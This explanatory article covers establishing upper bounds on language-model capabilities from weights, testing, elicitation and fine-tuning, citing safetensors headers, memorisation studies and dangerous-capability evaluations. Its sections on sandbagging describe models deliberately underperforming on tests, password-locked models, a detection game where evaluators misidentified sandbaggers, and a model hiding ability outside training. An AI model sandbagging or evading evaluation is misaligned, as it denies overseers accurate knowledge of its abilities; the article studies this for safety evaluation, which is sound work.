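# Establishing upper bounds on a neural network's capabilities by inspecting its weights

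## What it means to bound a model's abilities, and what its weights contain

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training sets through many small adjustments. The large language models behind today's chatbots are neural networks. A capability is what a model can do under stated conditions, and an upper bound on a capability is a claim that performance cannot exceed a stated level under those conditions. Someone who has a model's weights may hope to prove such a claim by examining them, because tests alone cannot. Passing a test shows that a model has an ability, but failing one may only mean that the tester asked badly. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that current testing methods cannot establish upper bounds, however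 thorough the tests.

### How a language model turns weights into text

A network's architecture is the number, kind and width of its layers and how they connect. Essentially all large language models in use have the transformer architecture. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes a transformer as a stack of layers, each of which takes in a sequence of vectors and outputs another of the same length.

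A separate program cuts the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network replaces each token with a vector, a row of numbers that it looks up in a table of weights, and adds numbers that encode the token's position. Each layer then applies two steps. The attention step moves information from one token to another. It multiplies every vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value, compares the query at each position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and adds up the values in proportion to how well their keys match the query. The feed-forward step treats each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets negative results to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. After the last layer, the network uses the final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token.

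A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. In a language model, each pass produces one token, which the program appends to the input before running the network again, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 passes. Only the text changes between passes, while the weights stay the same. Many models write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and these extra tokens carry partial results from one pass to the next. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite proofs that transformers with a chain of thought can solve strictly more problems than transformers without one.

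### What a weights file shows

Developers commonly publish weights in a format called safetensors. According to the format's reference page on docs.rs, a file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header, followed by the header and then the numbers. The header lists every block of numbers by name, with its numerical type, shape and place in the file. Hugging Face, which hosts many of these files, explains in its guide *Metadata Parsing* how to fetch the header without downloading the weights.

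Its example is GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. One entry in the header, "h.10.ln_1.weight", has a type of 32-bit floating point and a shape of 768. The name shows that the block is in layer 10, counting from zero, and 768 is the width of the model, meaning the length of the vectors that pass between layers. The highest layer number in the file is 11, so GPT-2 has twelve layers. The file holds 137,022,720 numbers of 32 bits each, or about 4.4 billion bits. BLOOM, a much larger open model, has 176,247,271,424 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 352 gigabytes.

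Parameter count, layer count, width and numerical precision can be read from a model's weights, though the parameter count needs some care. Hugging Face lists 20.6 billion 16-bit numbers for GPT-NeoX-20B and another 184,549,376 8-bit numbers. The second figure equals 44 × 2,048 × 2,048, which fits one fixed table for each of the model's 44 layers, marking the positions that a token may draw on. Training did not change these tables. California's statute on frontier models, as reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts, so these tables would not count as weights under it.

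The shapes in GPT-2's file do not show how many attention comparisons each layer runs in parallel or which function the feed-forward step applies. Those settings are in a separate configuration file or in the program that runs the model. The program can also change the network's depth. For example, it could send the vectors through the same twelve layers twice, making a single pass twice as deep without changing the weights. Inferring a network's depth from its file therefore assumes that the usual program runs it.

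The header doesn't record what text the developer trained on or how many arithmetic operations training took. The file also doesn't contain the search engine, code interpreter or instructions that the model will work with, because whoever deploys it chooses those later.

### Stating the bound

The missing tools raise the question of what a bound covers. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, notes that one can draw the boundary around the bare model or around the deployed system. For the bare model, a prompt or a tool's output is more input, whereas fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) changes the weights and so makes a different model. For the deployed system, even changing the prompt template or a tool makes a different system. Either choice is legitimate, but a claim that holds for the bare model may not hold for the same weights with a calculator attached.

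Once the boundary is settled, a bound on a bare model has this form. Take a task, meaning a supply of questions with correct answers, and a class of prompts in which to put the questions. Then:

*For every prompt in the class, with at most T output tokens and no further training, the probability of a correct answer is at most p.*

The probability is over the choice of question and any randomness in how the program picks tokens. Removing any part of the statement usually makes it false or empty.

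Testing cannot confirm that the bound holds "for every prompt". GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^470 possible prompts of 100 tokens. A single prompt that does better than p would refute the bound, but confirming it by trial would require testing all of them. The class of prompts also needs limits, because a prompt that already contains the answers would let almost any model score well.

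The statement should include the token budget T because the same weights perform very differently with and without tokens to reason with. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) had open reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters write chains of thought on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME, then erased the chains before the models answered. Accuracy fell by between 0.52 and 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. An upper bound based on the models' performance with their chains erased would have been far too low for the models as people use them.

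Readers most easily overlook the condition that the model gets no further training. If the bound allowed unlimited further training, it would cover anything that a network of this shape could become, rather than these particular weights. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes a model more likely to do things it can already do from training that expands what it can do. The name of a training method is not enough to identify which kind it is, since supervised fine-tuning can teach a new skill if the examples are good enough, and reinforcement learning may only amplify an old one.

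How much further training a bound should allow for depends partly on who might get hold of the model. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance, should roughly match what a motivated bad actor would put in, including fine-tuning. It adds that the result can always be improved and that there is no clear point at which to stop. A bound that assumes no further training may work well for a model that users can reach only through a company's servers, but it is much less useful once the weights have leaked.

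Finally, p has to be compared with the score from random guessing, which is 0.25 on four-option questions. A bound of 0.25 means the model has no skill, while a bound of 0.9 would rule out very little that a safety evaluator cares about.

### The two premises

Any argument for such a bound needs a claim about the network and a claim about the task. The network claim is that, under the stated conditions, the network has at most R of some resource, such as stored bits or computing steps that must happen one after another. The task claim is that scoring above p takes more than R of that resource. Together the claims imply the bound, but the argument fails if either is false.

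The size of a weight file can be enough to prove that a model cannot do a task. Suppose someone generates two billion random decimal digits, and the task is to return the digit at any requested position. Each digit carries about 3.32 bits of information, so the list carries about 6.64 billion bits, while the GPT-2 file holds about 4.38 billion. If the program always picks the most probable token, the weights and the wording of the prompt determine every answer. The prompt adds at most about 16,000 bits, because GPT-2 accepts no more than 1,024 tokens. GPT-2 models can therefore give at most about 2 to the power of 4.38 billion different complete sets of answers, but there are about 2 to the power of 6.64 billion possible lists. For all but a vanishing fraction of those lists, no GPT-2 can get every digit right, however it is trained.

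The storage argument no longer works if we replace the random digits with the first two billion digits of π. The new list is just as long and passes the usual statistical tests for randomness, and the network is the same. But a short program can compute any digit of π, so the task no longer needs 6.64 billion bits of storage. GPT-2 would no doubt still fail, but the storage argument can't explain why. No general method can certify that an arbitrary list has no short rule behind it.

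The claim about the task tends to be the weak point, for a reason that applies beyond lists. We can show that a network has at most R of a resource by writing down how it computes and counting. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) does this for Google's Gemma 3 models. The resource is opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can carry out without passing through interpretable intermediate steps such as a chain of thought. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that calculates an upper limit on this depth for any neural network. If somebody later finds a way to write the same computation with less depth, the limit gets tighter, but the old one was still correct. Showing that a task needs more than R is harder because it requires ruling out every possible method, including those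 nobody has thought of.

He and colleagues treat one forward pass as a shallow circuit, a computation whose number of sequential steps does not grow with the length of the input, and define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy any shallow circuit can reach on it. The network claim is then a theorem. The ceiling is known for a family of problems in abstract algebra, in which the input is a sequence of elements of a finite group (for instance, ways of rearranging a set of objects) and the answer is their product. For the group A5, which consists of 60 rearrangements of five objects, the ceiling is chance, 1 in 60. Nobody knows the ceiling for MATH-500 or AIME, so the drops in accuracy reported above are measurements of particular models, not bounds.

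Even the result for A5 depends on an unproven conjecture, at least at the numerical precision that He and colleagues assume in their main text. Their shallow circuits belong to TC0, the class of circuits with fixed depth and polynomial size whose gates can compute majorities. Multiplying elements of A5 is among the hardest problems in NC1, a class that contains TC0 and allows depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length. Most specialists believe that NC1 is strictly larger than TC0, but no one has proved it, and an unconditional proof that TC0 circuits fail on A5 would do so.

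### Bounds on a shape and bounds on particular weights

The argument about random digits used the number of weights and their precision but not their values, so it holds for every possible setting of the weights. Bounds of this kind are architecture-level bounds. The theorems of He and colleagues are also architecture-level, since they cover every transformer however it was trained. But the constants in these theorems depend on the transformer and how it is run. The constants determine which shallow circuits the transformer is compared with, and the ceiling on A5 applies only once inputs are long enough relative to them. The theorems do not give the length at which a particular model will start to fail.

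A weight-specific bound depends on the trained values. For example, two tokens might have identical rows in a model's embedding table, which supplies a vector for each token. Two prompts that differ only in that token then give the network the same input, so it responds to both with the same probabilities. If the correct answers differ, the probabilities of getting each one right add up to at most 1, so average accuracy over the pair is at most one half. Mahran's general principle is that a model cannot perform a task requiring a distinction it does not draw. The bound is rigorous, and anyone with the file can verify it by comparing the two rows. But it holds only for prompts in which the word appears as that single token, and a user might spell it out letter by letter. A few steps of fine-tuning that changed one of the rows would also invalidate it.

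Because of that fragility, only architecture-level bounds hold regardless of who produced the weights. A proof about one set of values is true of that set even if an adversary chose it, but it has to be redone for each new file, and few proofs are as easy as comparing two rows. In practice, most claims that depend on trained values rely on some method of interpreting them, and that method may have been checked only on models trained in the ordinary way. A developer who wanted to hide a skill could look for values on which the method fails. To get around an architecture-level bound, the developer would have to change the network's shape or the program that runs it. The bound also survives fine-tuning, provided that the fine-tuner adds no layers or weights. But it has to hold for the most capable network that could ever have that shape, so it is usually far above what the particular network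 can do.

Some limits cannot be calculated from the weights alone. One is the version of opaque serial depth that Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. It can be calculated before training, and later prompting or reinforcement learning does not change it. The calculation requires the training recipe and the deployment set-up as well as the architecture. A token counts as an interpretable step only if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human-understandable material, and a weights file does not record that history.

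### Who wants such bounds

Evaluators at AI companies and government institutes want upper bounds on capabilities for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system poses acceptable risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one built on an "inability argument", the claim that a system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, develops such an argument for cyberattacks, using tests on proxy tasks as evidence. An evaluator at the company that trained the model knows its history and can control who fine-tunes it, so a weight-specific bound would be enough.

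Regulators have so far used a cruder measure, the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). A provider may contest the resulting classification by showing, from the model's capabilities, that it presents no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The provider must rebut the presumption, according to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), so in effect it has to argue for an upper bound on what the model can do. California's threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 operations, and the statute, as published by CounselStack, counts later fine-tuning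 towards the total.

The most demanding case involves parties who do not trust one another, such as two governments that have agreed not to build systems above a certain level. Neither can rely on the other's account of how it trained a model, or guarantee that no one will retrain the other's model. An architecture-level bound would avoid both problems, but the parties would still have to confirm that the file they inspect is the one in use and that the program running it is the one they expect.

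## What testing can establish: successes prove ability, failures do not prove its absence

Most evaluators judge what a model can do by testing it, so the case for inspecting weights depends on what testing can establish. If a model solves a hard problem whose answer it could not have guessed or copied, then its weights, run by the program used in the test, can solve that problem, and no number of later failures changes that. A single success does not show that the model is reliable, though. If a model solves exactly one of 1,000 randomly chosen problems, the 95% lower confidence limit on its success rate is only about 0.005%.

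Evaluators have to rule out guessing and copying. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions on biology relevant to weapons. They found that always picking the longest option scored 46%, against 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) let models browse the web during hacking exercises, so they first blocked a list of sites that carried solutions.

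A model that fails a test may lack the skill, but it may also have misread the prompt, refused, run out of tokens or mishandled a tool. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI put free-response questions about the stages of a biological attack to gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights the company was preparing to publish. The version with its safety training intact scored zero because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a copy to comply and to do better at biology, and the copy scored above the human expert baseline of roughly 20%. Some of that gain was new skill, but the original score of zero was due only to refusal.

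### What a run of failures measures

Suppose a model succeeds with probability p on a prompt drawn at random from some collection. If the draws are independent, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this probability 5%, because any larger p would produce n straight failures less than one time in twenty. For 1,000 failures, the limit is about 0.3%. In general it is roughly 3/n, so an evaluator who wants to exclude a success rate above one in a million needs about three million failures.

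The calculation assumes that each try is a fresh draw. If the 1,000 failures were 100 attempts at each of ten problems, the evaluator knows a lot about those ten but has a sample of only ten from the wider collection. The 95% upper limit on the share of problems that the model can solve is then about 26%. Such small samples are common when each test is expensive to build. Wallace and colleagues tested whether models could break into five simulated computer networks, and every model failed on all five unless it received hints. Even if the five were a random sample of such networks, the 95% upper limit on the share that a model could break into would be about 45%. Wallace and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion because four of the five networks were easy, and they expect that a professional could solve them all. They argue that a model failing there lacks skills that real attacks would also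 need. This argument depends on their judgment of the tasks, not on the number of failures.

A 0.3% limit on the success rate applies to each try, so someone who can check each result can keep going until one works. At a true rate of 0.3%, about 230 tries give a 50% chance of at least one success, and 1,000 tries give a 95% chance. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to a model's scores on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string. They projected that the model would solve 75% of the challenges with 367 attempts at each. They think that many attempts may be feasible for a well-funded group searching published code for flaws, but needing so many would probably deter an attacker who has to stay unnoticed on a live system.

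The hardest limitation to remove is that the success rate p is an average over the evaluator's own collection of prompts. Suppose one phrase reliably brings out a skill but appears in only one in a million of those prompts. A random sample of 1,000 prompts will miss it 99.9% of the time. The evaluator will then correctly report a success rate below 0.3%, yet anyone who knows the phrase will succeed every time. Random sampling therefore can't establish a bound that covers every prompt in a class. Elicitation narrows the gap between measured and achievable performance, but evaluators can't tell when they have done enough of it.

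### A low score that three numbers could raise

Recent experiments on a small open model show that a carefully measured score can be far below what the weights support. Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has about 750 million weights, scores about 7% on MATH-500, one of the two sets of mathematics problems He and colleagues used, when it writes a chain of thought at its developer's recommended settings for reasoning tests.

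In one of several experiments in which language models read weights directly, Takehi and colleagues (2026) at MIT gave the small model's weights to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship language model, with a budget of 50 batches of practice problems, and asked it to improve the model without any ordinary training. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, reports that Astra changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total, and that the MATH-500 score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), a working note by another group, describes the MIT findings as initial results.

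Kundu repeated the experiment on the same model with a different editor, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and wrote down the grading rules before the first run. He allowed 10, 25 or 50 batches of 64 practice problems and then tested each edited model four times on all 500 problems.

| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 score | Answers cut off at 32,768 tokens | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 6.7% | 93.3% | none |
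| Temperature control, scale 0.68 | 20.9% | 79.0% | 1,024 |
| Temperature control, scale 0.6 | 22.1% | 76.9% | 1,024 |
| Edit after 10 batches | 51.4% | 39.1% | 18.5 million |
| Edit after 25 batches | 55.2% | 28.8% | 8,192 |
| Edit after 50 batches | 58.1% | 32.7% | 6,144 |

The third column shows why the starting score was low. In more than nine answers out of ten, the unedited model wrote until it hit the token limit, usually repeating a phrase that began with "Wait", and the grader marked the answer wrong. All of the answers it finished were correct, so the 6.7% score measured how often the model stopped before the limit.

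Claude made the model stop more often with two kinds of edit. The first shrank the scores of all possible next tokens by a constant factor, which has nearly the same effect as raising the temperature, the setting that controls how often the program picks a less probable token. The second lowered the score of "Wait" and raised the score of the marker that ends the model's reasoning. In the 10-batch run, a fault in Kundu's software hindered direct edits to those tokens, so Claude achieved a similar result by altering eight large matrices, which changed 18.5 million weights.

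The temperature controls apply only the first change. They score 20.9% and 22.1% on MATH-500, which accounts for about a third of the gain there. They account for nearly all of the gain on IFEval, a test of following instructions. An evaluator could get much of the same effect without opening the weights file. In Kundu's single-sample runs on the unedited model, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 increased the score from 7.8% to 19.6%.

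The 50-batch edit consists of three multipliers: 0.68 for all token scores, 0.7 for four variants of "Wait" and 1.25 for the end-of-reasoning marker. Three numbers cannot hold a method for solving competition problems, so the rest of the weights must already have contained it. Gemma 3 270M, a smaller Google model that rarely falls into loops, served as a control. Claude's edit moved its score from 9.2% to 8.3%, which is within the margin of error, and Takehi and colleagues could not improve it either. These results fit the idea that the edits to Qwen removed an obstacle that Gemma did not have, but they are also failed attempts at elicitation, so they do not prove a ceiling on Gemma's ability.

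Kundu made only one run for each budget, so the differences between his three edits mean little. But the gap between 7% and more than 50% is much larger than the error, and it appeared with all three budgets. The 58.1% score is also not an upper bound on the edited model's ability, because about a third of its answers still ran out of tokens, most of them without looping, and 85% of the answers that finished were right.

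### Models that underperform on purpose

Anyone who read Qwen's answers would have noticed the loops. A model that does badly on purpose and leaves no such trace is harder to evaluate. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test sandbagging. It could happen because a developer wants the model to look harmless, or because the model has learned to treat tests differently from ordinary use.

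To study this problem, researchers take a model whose real ability they know and train it to perform poorly unless the prompt contains a password that only they hold. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, trace the method to work by Greenblatt and colleagues in 2024 and Hofstätter and colleagues in 2025, which found that fine-tuning on a few good examples brings the locked ability back. Some experiments also recovered it by training the model to stop refusing requests, and Tice and colleagues (2024) found that adding random noise to the weights sometimes raised a sandbagging model's score. Most of these studies focused on whether evaluators can recover an ability they know is there, and less on whether evaluators without that knowledge can tell a model that is holding back from one that is weak.

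Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether people could detect models that sandbag, or deliberately underperform. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on some tests. A second team of three or four people tried to identify those two. In the first phase, the second team had 160 person-hours and could do anything except train the models. They classified one of the five correctly. They suspected all three honest models, and the only model they would recommend for deployment was a sandbagger.

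Reading transcripts did not help much, partly because the detectors' expectations affected how they read them. One of the honest models was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, which the detectors already had as a trusted reference, with added layers that pass their input through unchanged. The extra layers made it look like a larger model, so the detectors expected more from it and found its ordinary mistakes suspicious. Changing the prompt also misled them. They looked for prompts that produced a surprising jump in score, but the honest models' scores jumped as much as those of one of the sandbaggers, sometimes after prompts unrelated to the task.

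The detectors also used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. They trained the probes to separate honest statements from dishonest ones and ran them while the models took the tests. The probes gave clearly raised scores for the model that underperformed broadly, and did so more consistently than for any other model. They also fired on harmless stylistic habits in an honest model, and they failed on the second sandbagger, which underperformed on only one kind of test. The probe scores were the best evidence the detectors had in the first phase, but the detectors gave them little weight because they could not be sure what the probes were responding to.

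In the second phase the detectors had 80 more person-hours and could fine-tune the models. For each test they took one problem that was hard for the model, got a correct solution from a stronger model, and trained on that single example. The broad sandbagger's scores rose above the password-unlocked level on every test, and the detectors identified it. They also cleared one honest model, for two correct out of five. They ran out of time to try the method on capture-the-flag challenges, the only test on which the second sandbagger deliberately underperformed. Taylor and colleagues tried it after the contest, and training on one example raised that model's score by 35 percentage points.

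The password raised the same score by only 13 points, so some of the 35 points probably came from the example. Honest models gained too. One improved by 10 points on graduate-level science questions, and most of the models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe, because the computer opponent always played the same way and the example contained a winning sequence of moves. Fine-tuning is therefore a poor way to detect sandbagging, since a model's score can rise even if it was not hiding anything.

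An evaluator who wants an upper bound needs the highest score the model can reach, so if training adds a little skill, the bound is only somewhat too high. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. Training the broad sandbagger on an example from one task usually raised its scores on the others as well. The second sandbagger was harder to unlock, since training it on other kinds of problem did not change its capture-the-flag score. Training the models to stop refusing raised no scores, unlike in the earlier studies.

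Under the contest's rules, no honest model could score more than five points below the model it was built from. Taylor and colleagues explain that they needed this rule because nobody has a reliable way to verify that a model has lost an ability. Two of the honest models had lost around ten points on capture-the-flag challenges as a side effect of fine-tuning, so the organisers removed that test for both. Although the organisers had trained these models themselves, they could not rule out that the models still had the ability.

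### Fine-tuning as evidence of absence

If one worked example can bring out a hidden skill, then a model that still fails after fine-tuning on thousands of good examples probably does not have it. This is the strongest argument for absence that behaviour alone can provide. A score that stays flat under fine-tuning is evidence against a dormant skill that a little training would have exposed, and it shows that this amount of training did not build a new one. A rising score is ambiguous, since the training may have created the skill. When the score stays flat, the evaluator can replace the condition "no further training" in the bound with "no more than this much training of this type", which is much closer to what a regulator wants to know about a model whose weights are public.

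The argument assumes that the training was good. Good training requires correct examples or a reliable way to score answers, and open-ended work such as research may have neither. Taylor and colleagues add that a model trained to reason in its own style may do worse after learning from another model's solutions. Careless training can also lower a score for reasons unrelated to ability. For example, when the detectors trained models to stop refusing, performance fell on most of the tests.

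Using training to reveal a model's abilities also assumes that the model does not resist. A model might perform well wherever it can tell that it is being trained, leaving little for the training to correct, and go back to underperforming elsewhere. Reinforcement learning has nothing to reward if the model never makes a successful attempt. Training on supplied examples avoids this problem because the examples do not depend on what the model tries. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags for reasons of its own, and nobody has yet shown how large the difference is.

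O'Brien and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that fine-tuning can separate a missing skill from a suppressed one. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For some models, they first removed documents containing terms associated with dangerous biology, up to 8.4% of the main training documents. Other models were trained on all the documents and then received a safeguard called circuit breaking, a form of fine-tuning that scrambles the network's internal activity on chosen topics. Both groups scored low on the biology questions and about as well as an untreated model on general knowledge, so these tests alone would have given an evaluator little reason to treat them differently.

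When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on unrelated general text, the circuit-breaking safeguard quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' biology scores did not change. They then fine-tuned on the dangerous topic, using 305 million tokens of scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Earlier safeguards of the latter kind had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Circuit breaking had left the suppressed knowledge in the weights, whereas the filtered models behaved as though they had never acquired it.

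The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors and used 305 million tokens, roughly 1/1,800 of the text on which the models had originally trained. Resistance at that scale does not show that a better-funded attacker would fail. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and they did well when it included a passage containing the answer. No defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested survived fine-tuning combined with such passages. The experiment therefore supports a bound on what the models can recall unaided, but not on what a person could do with the models and reference texts.

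Partial filtering seems to achieve much less. OpenAI kept only about half of several biology-related datasets when it trained gpt-oss-120b, yet Wallace and colleagues found that it did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that reduction.

The same study is the most thorough published attempt by a developer to find the upper limit of a model's capabilities by training it as an attacker would. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They continued gpt-oss-120b's reinforcement learning with a reward for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero. For biology, they added a web browser and specialist datasets. For hacking, they trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges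 with a terminal and a browser.

Biology scores rose substantially, but the trained model beat OpenAI's earlier model o3 on only one of the company's biology evaluations, by a single point, and scored below it on the rest. Hacking scores barely changed. The small gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and other methods, such as training on successful solutions or generating several next steps and choosing the best, added no more than four points. OpenAI rates a model's capability as "High" if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach this level in biology and chemistry or in hacking, even after this training, and OpenAI published the weights.

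Wallace and colleagues themselves give most of the reasons why that conclusion is weaker than the effort behind it suggests. Their hacking data included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, their tools were basic, and an attacker could retrain the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Many of the failures in the hacking tests had little to do with hacking. The model managed its time badly, mishandled tools and abandoned promising approaches too early, and better software around it might fix some of these problems. The conclusion also relies partly on fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b being mostly below o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High, but that earlier judgement rested on tests too.

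### When a developer cannot rule a capability out

Developers' safety policies increasingly depend on whether they can make a convincing case that a model lacks a dangerous ability. In 2025, as O'Brien and colleagues recount, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution. Both companies applied safeguards because they lacked a convincing upper bound, and neither claimed to have shown that its model had the dangerous ability.

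In August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, one step above High, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it classified Astra as its first Critical model, and two days later it began releasing it to a limited set of customers.

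A year earlier, OpenAI's model had failed on easy simulated networks and barely improved under hostile training, so OpenAI's argument that it lacked the ability left a wide margin for mistakes in the tests. That margin shrinks as models improve. Once a model passes most of the tests that evaluators can build, they have few failures to cite as evidence of inability, and they need evidence other than its behaviour to set an upper bound.

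## Parameter count: a firm limit on stored knowledge, a loose one on skill

The size of a weights file is evidence of what a model cannot do, however the model behaves. The argument about GPT-2 and the random digits works for any network. A network with N weights of b bits each has at most 2^(N × b) settings, so it can give at most that many different sets of answers to a given list of questions. Suppose someone fixes the architecture and then draws L bits of correct answers at random. There are 2^L equally likely answer keys, so the chance that at least one setting reproduces the correct key is at most 2^(N × b − L). If L exceeds N × b by only 100 bits, that chance is below one in 10^30.

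The limit holds however many tokens the network generates. Apart from random sampling, the weights and the prompt determine every token in a chain of thought, so even a million tokens add no information about the answer key. The random choices don't help on average either, because they are independent of the key. The limit also holds after fine-tuning, which moves the network from one of its 2^(N × b) settings to another. Only a longer prompt or an outside source, such as a search tool, can add more bits.

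A network with one billion 16-bit weights can hold at most 16 billion bits, while a list of one billion random 128-bit strings contains 128 billion. For all but a vanishingly small fraction of such lists, the network can store at most about 129 million strings, or 13% of the list, whatever the training method. This is slightly more than the 125 million found by dividing 16 billion by 128, because the weights can be set to favour whichever strings are easiest to get right.

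Most facts take far fewer bits to specify than an encryption key. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of the year an institution was founded. If about 500 years are plausible, specifying the right one takes about 9 bits. A billion 16-bit weights have room for almost 1.8 billion such facts, but experiments suggest that ordinary training stores far fewer.

### How many bits training stores in a weight

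To measure storage, researchers need facts whose information content they know exactly. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented people, each with a name from a pool of 160 million and a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. These attributes, together with a random pronoun, come to about 47.6 bits per person. Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks of 1 million to 500 million weights from scratch on short English biographies of these people. They then measured how much probability each network gave to the correct names and attributes, ignoring the filler words. A network that gives the right birthday a probability of 1 has stored all of the birthday's bits, and one that does no better than chance has stored none.

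When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best networks stored just over 2 bits per weight, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 appearances, the maximum fell to about 1 bit. Rounding the trained weights from 16 bits to 8 made almost no difference, but rounding them to 4 bits cut storage to 0.7 bits per weight.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used data with no patterns. They drew tokens at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence of 64 tokens carried 704. A model that assigns a sequence probability q can be used to encode it in −log₂ q bits, and they counted the saving relative to 704 bits as memorised information. They added up the savings over ever larger datasets until the total stopped rising. For one network of 6.86 million weights, the total levelled off at about 25 million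 bits, or 3.65 bits per weight. The average across networks was 3.51 bits per weight in a 16-bit format and 3.83 in a 32-bit format, so doubling the precision added only about 9%. They summarise their results as 3.6 bits per parameter.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data test on a different family of transformers, using random labels, and found only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per weight. The table converts all these figures into the number of 9-bit facts a billion weights would hold.

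| Source of the figure | Bits per weight | 9-bit facts in a billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Counting limit for a 16-bit file | 16 | 1.8 billion |
| Morris and colleagues, 32-bit | 3.83 | 430 million |
| Morris and colleagues, summary figure | 3.6 | 400 million |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 appearances | about 2 | 220 million |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 appearances | about 1 | 110 million |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78–0.83 | 87–92 million |
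| Allen-Zhu and Li, rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 | 78 million |

Only the top row is a proven upper limit, while the lower rows record what a particular training run achieved. Morris and colleagues call their result a "clear upper-bound" in one place, but they also explain that training may miss the best weights, so they are "only ever measuring a lower bound". A better training method, or setting the weights by direct calculation, could raise the figures in the lower rows.

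Theory also suggests that the total number of bits matters more than the number of weights. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, cite results showing that, under some assumptions, a network can memorise Q arbitrary question-answer pairs with only about √Q weights. Those weights must still contain about Q bits, so each one needs a very precise value. An inspector who doesn't trust whoever produced a file should therefore calculate the limit from its full 16 bits per weight.

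The inspector may be able to lower that number for a particular file. If an 8-bit copy gives exactly the same answers to a list of questions, then 8 bits per weight are enough to account for the original's performance on that list. This bound applies only to those weights and to the questions on which someone has compared the two copies.

### Why a full list says nothing about one fact

The counting argument shows that a model must get some answers on a long random list wrong, but not which ones, because any single fact would fit easily. A 5,000-word technical document compresses to less than 100,000 bits, under one part in 30,000 of what a billion weights hold at 3.6 bits each. A safety evaluator therefore can't use the size of a normal language model to rule out that it has stored a few dangerous documents.

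Allen-Zhu and Li point out that no such limit exists for a single fixed dataset, because the network's architecture could contain the whole dataset and reproduce it without any trainable weights. Their theorem therefore concerns datasets drawn at random. An ordinary transformer's architecture can store little, because the code that runs the network is tiny compared with the weights, and an inspector can add the code's length to the size of the weights.

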